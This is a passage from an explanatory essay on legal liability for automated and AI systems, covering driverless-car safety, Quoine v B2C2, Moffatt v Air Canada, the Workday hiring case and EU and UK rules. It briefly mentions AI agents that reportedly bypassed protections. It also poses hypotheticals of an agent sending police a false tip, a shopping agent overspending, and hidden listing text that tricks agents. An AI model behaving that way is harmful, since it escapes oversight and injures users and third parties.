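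Deaths are too rare to show yet whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Human driving in the United States results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of Utah's pilot, even a fleet with no deaths in 271.3 million miles could have a true rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but software might fail rarely and catastrophically in situations that people handle easily.

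The human figure also covers all drivers, drunk or sober, so comparing Waymo with it does not directly test whether Waymo meets Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful people drive, which makes their crash rate hard to measure. Some may match Waymo's record, though few could be sure of it. To do so, a careful driver would need to have about one-nineteenth as many serious crashes as the average driver, and fewer than a fifth as many crashes with injuries.

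### When severe harm does not rule out automation

Singapore's 2020 framework did not settle what to do about driverless vehicles, where the possible harm is severe but putting a person in the loop is impractical. Comparing the car with a human driver gives an answer.

Let *L* be the loss from a serious crash. If the software has such a crash with probability *p* over a given distance, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a human driver has one with probability *q*, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. The software does less harm if

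*p* × *L* < *q* × *L*

and *L* cancels out, leaving *p* < *q*. A crash at a given speed is as bad for a pedestrian whoever was driving. High severity is therefore no reason in itself to prefer the human. It makes the choice between them matter more, and it calls for better evidence about which of them crashes less. On Waymo's figures, *p* is about a twentieth of *q* on the streets where its cars operate.

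*L* cancels only if software and human crashes are about equally bad. Software that crashed half as often but at twice the speed could easily do more harm, so it is important to count serious injuries separately. Software also makes correlated mistakes. If an update makes the software misjudge school crossings, every car in the fleet is dangerous on the same morning, rather than the one car a person would be driving. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB and the federal road safety regulator opened investigations. They were right to investigate, because a fleet with a good average safety record can still have a fault that engineers should fix.

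People can still help a driverless car when it has time to wait. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker about an unusual scene, such as a street partly blocked by a removal van. The car can stop until it gets a reply, much like an AI agent at a checkpoint. There wouldn't be time for this if a child ran out from between two parked cars.

Waymo cites a RAND study which found that allowing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would generally prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city, and that software would cause 90 a year if allowed now or 20 a year if the city waited ten years. Waiting would mean 100 more deaths over the decade. If the software kept improving on the road, starting early would cause no extra deaths later. The argument for starting early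 is weaker if an early disaster would turn the public against the technology, or if a company that already has permission has less reason to improve.

Driverless cars may also kill different people from those human drivers would have killed. A software fault could kill a sober pedestrian on a well-lit crossing who might have been in little danger from a human driver. A lower total number of deaths doesn't reduce the explanation or compensation the company owes that pedestrian's family. A regulator can be right to allow the cars and still hold the company to account for each death.

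A regulator can apply the comparison only if it knows how far the cars have driven. US companies must report crashes, but they don't have to report their mileage or how much of it was driverless. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers the figures. It also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, and 10 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Without the mileage, it could not tell whether either company's cars were safer than a human driver. A regulator could fix this by making mileage reports a condition of every driverless permit.

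## In court: who is bound by what software agrees, promises or does

Britain's law on driverless cars makes a company, named in advance, responsible for how each car drives. No statute does this for most other software. When a trading program makes a very bad deal or a chatbot gives wrong advice, judges have to decide who is responsible under the ordinary law of contract, negligence or discrimination.

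### Bitcoin at midnight

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, which means that it kept trading going by constantly offering to buy and sell. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how its software came to sell a customer's bitcoin for almost nothing:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported this was switched off.
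2. Over the next six days, trading used up the remaining orders until hardly any were left.
3. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, another cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
4. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen: 10 bitcoin for one ether. That was now the best price on offer.

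The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, so the customers paid about 250 times that. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Most of that came from a customer who owned only about 13.5 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, relying on Quoine's terms, which made a filled order "irreversible". Quoine replied that its customers had bought by mistake, so the contracts were not binding.

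### What the programmer knew

In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But at midnight on 19 April, nobody at B2C2 knew that a contract existed.

All five judges treated the trades as contracts. The majority cited an English case in which insurance policies issued by software bound the insurer even while the insurer was unaware of them. Contract law is stricter here than the Australian court was when it let the tax office disown a computer-generated letter because no official had made up their mind.

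Four of the five judges then looked to what Boonen knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so they could trace the price back to the person who had chosen it. They asked whether he had programmed it knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept that price, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

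The trial judge had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant code. The majority also considered what he learned from then until the contract was made. Otherwise a trader could discover a glitch in a rival's system, leave the program running and claim not to have known.

Two academic critics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that knowing the type of mistake is enough. Someone who writes a program to look for misplaced decimal points knows what kind of error it will exploit, even without knowing who will make it.

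Boonen passed this test. He had included the fallback price to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a very unusual market, and had lowered it twice. He thought trades at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how they might come about. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work. This was a mistake about the circumstances of the contract, not about the price as such, and a mistake of that kind does not make a contract void.

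So Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. The trial judge had refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that this would cause it substantial hardship, and had left damages to be decided later.

The best argument for the majority's approach is that both sides chose to trade through programs and neither had bargained for a right to review the results. Traders also need to know when a deal is final. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin through nine other exchanges. Quoine could have reserved a right to cancel absurd trades. It had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel them, but the courts held that the warning was not part of the contract.

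### The dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, agreed that the contracts were not void, but would have let Quoine set them aside under the more flexible rules of equity. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought it anything but a gross error. B2C2 itself had seen it as one. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

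Mance objected that the majority's test ignores the best evidence. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market can see the mistake, and a court will take the state of the market into account. But the majority asked what Boonen had believed long before the trades. To win, Quoine had to show either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or that he thought every trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Any legitimate reason for choosing the price would therefore protect B2C2, however absurd the trade. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever a malfunction produces.

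He also answered the main objections. Certainty matters in business, but it must sometimes give way to justice, and a court could still refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the bitcoin. Quoine was careless, but the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. Quoine could have written a better contract, but so could most people who rely on the law of mistake. In his view, it was unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as somebody's error.

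Mance seems right on these facts. Undoing the trades would have cost B2C2 little except the windfall, and nobody could think that panic alone explained a price 250 times the market rate. His test is harder to apply to a price three times the market rate, which might result from panic or a typing error, and a trader might then have to wait for a court to decide whether the deal stood. Exchanges can avoid much of this uncertainty by announcing beforehand how far a price must be from the market rate before they will cancel a trade.

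### When no programmer chose the price

The majority's test works only if a price can be traced back to a person. The trial judge had already said that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Fu notes in *Algorithmic Contracts* that even simpler programs are hard to fit within rules that assume two people are thinking about an offer.

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent finds coffee listed at $40 a tonne because the seller left two zeros off $4,000. It orders 50 tonnes for $2,000. Nobody at the wholesaler chose that price, and the engineers who trained the underlying model never considered coffee prices. If a court looks only for a programmer who knew of the mistake, it will find none, and the wholesaler will keep $200,000 worth of coffee.

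The agent's log might even contain a note that the price looked like an error, but that isn't a programmer's knowledge either. A court could extend the majority's test, since it also covers what the person running the program learns before the contract forms. But a wholesaler that never reads its agent's logs wouldn't learn of the note, so under a test of actual knowledge it would benefit from not supervising the agent. Asking what the wholesaler *should* have known helps, although the majority's version of that test also requires unconscionable conduct.

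Mance's test would work here unchanged, because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader, not on how the software arrived at it. That is a strong reason to prefer it for AI agents.

### A chatbot's promise

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests made after travel.

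Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada offered a $200 coupon and would not pay the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that site. The defence would have been odd even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are regularly held responsible for what their employees tell customers.

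Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that the right answer was on the linked page, but it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. It also relied on terms in its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy.

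The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. (It seems to have added up the fares wrongly. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, so Moffatt should have received C$10 more.)

The lawyer Barry Sookman called *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development of the law (Sookman, 2024), and its reach is limited. As a small-claims ruling, it does not bind other courts. The tribunal also found Air Canada careless, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. To win, a customer must also have relied reasonably on the chatbot's answer. Somebody who talked the chatbot into offering a business-class seat for a dollar would probably get nothing, because they would know that the airline hadn't meant it.

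### A vendor that rejects job applicants

Air Canada was responsible for a chatbot on its own website. It is less clear whether a company that supplies screening software to an employer is responsible for the results.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. According to the court papers, which Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, all of them turned him down, often within minutes and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

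American employment discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. A legal agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so the possible agent here is Workday itself, not its software. In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the agent claim proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the first claim failed because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers, and the second survived because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

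On this reasoning, a company that sells a spreadsheet for sorting applicants is probably not an agent, because the employer still decides whom to reject. Many products fall in between. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the vendor can say that the recruiter decided, but applicants lower down would have good reason to say that the software rejected them.

Suing the vendor makes sense if the alleged bias is in a shared tool. Each employer may have rejected Mobley only once, which proves little, while Workday's records could show a pattern across thousands of applicants. The vendor can also correct the tool for everyone. However, employers choose their own criteria, and Workday should not be liable for a requirement that an employer added against its advice.

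In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* explains that this let Mobley notify other people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday. They can win without proving intent to discriminate if the software disproportionately harmed older people without a good enough reason. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute does not give job applicants this protection, citing two federal appeals courts that agree.

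Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March. According to the law firm FMG Law, the court again let claims proceed in June 2026, including the theory that the software disadvantages disabled people by relying on signs such as gaps in employment. These rulings determine what Mobley may try to prove, but do not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### California bars one excuse

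California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with the kind of argument the tribunal thought Air Canada was making. A company sued for harm allegedly caused by AI that it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute removes a defence but does not create a new claim. A plaintiff still has to show, for example, that the company was careless. The company can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly to blame. The maker of Matthias's learning lift could not tell a Californian court that the lift had acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable engineer would have predicted what the lift learned to do. If the court agreed, a negligence claim would probably fail because the harm was not foreseeable, and the responsibility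 gap would remain.

### Europe's liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive narrows that gap further because liability under it doesn't require carelessness. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into their own laws. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

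A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it does. The lift maker therefore could not escape liability by pointing out that the lift had changed its settings after installation. It could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

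Someone who claims must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult with software that even its maker can't fully explain. The directive helps in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
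- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company must then disprove it.

The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It would allow a claim by a passenger injured by the lift, but not by Matthias's executive, who missed a meeting and cost the firm money, a borrower wrongly refused by a bank, or an applicant rejected by biased software.

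The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help such people in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to prove fault. Without the directive, they have to rely on each country's ordinary rules, along with data protection and discrimination law.

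### Agents acting unsupervised

Regulators can act without a lawsuit. On 8 October 2026 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of AI agents. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems in some reported cases. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

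This leaves open which organisation has to comply. Data protection law puts most duties on the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data. If an employer tells an agent to investigate a complaint and the agent decides whose emails to search, the employer has set the purpose but not really the method. It still seems right to treat the employer as the controller, because it chose to let the agent make that decision. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence on this question, among others, to help it prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

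Even when it is obvious which organisation is responsible, that organisation may not know what its agent has done. Suppose a company tests its own agent on the live internet, and the agent sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company built and used the agent, so it is clearly responsible. But if nobody reads the test logs for several weeks, detectives may question an innocent man before the company learns of the tip.

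He could sue, and if California law applied, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously. But he would need to know that the tip came from an AI agent, and he would probably have to prove carelessness.

### One mistaken purchase

The ICO warned in a January 2026 report that an agent may misinterpret its instructions and cause loss to its user or others (ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*). Suppose Lena, who lives in an EU country, subscribes to a shopping assistant. One company sells the assistant under its own brand, and another developed the AI model it runs on. She asks it for a 36-volt electric bicycle battery under €400. The assistant orders a made-to-order 48-volt battery and pays €640 with her card. EU consumers can normally return online purchases within 14 days, but not goods made to the buyer's specifications.

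The seller can probably keep the money, because Lena gave the assistant her card and let it buy things. National law would decide, but the two tests from the Quoine case lead to the same result. The seller's programmer did not set out to exploit a mistake, and no reasonable seller would find an order for a 48-volt battery at the list price strange. The result would be different if the seller had hidden text in its listing to trick shopping agents into buying the more expensive model, because then it would have known what kind of mistake it was causing.

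Lena's best claim is against the company that sells the assistant. She has a contract with it, and its product failed to follow the voltage and the limit she set. If the company advertised that the assistant never exceeds a budget, she can rely on that promise much as Moffatt relied on the chatbot's. Her loss is €640 minus what she can get for the battery. The claim is weaker if the assistant showed her the order and she tapped "confirm". A court should then ask whether the screen displayed the voltage and the price clearly, and how many such requests she had to handle that day.

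She has little chance of recovering her loss from the model's developer. She has no contract with it, the Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses, and negligence law in many countries rarely does either. The company that sells the assistant might recover the money from the developer if their contract makes the developer responsible. Singapore's guidance recommends agreeing in advance how responsibility is divided.

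Suppose Lena fits the battery without noticing the voltage, and it overheats, burns her hand and sets fire to her garage. If the assistant came onto the market after the directive took effect, she can claim for the injury and the damage without proving that anyone was careless. The company that put its brand on the assistant counts as its manufacturer. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Both might argue that the assistant only placed an order and that the battery worked as designed. No court has yet ruled on such a case under the new rules. The manufacturer and developer would also point to the voltage printed on the label, and a court could reduce Lena's compensation for overlooking it, much as the Florida jury divided the fault between Tesla and the driver.
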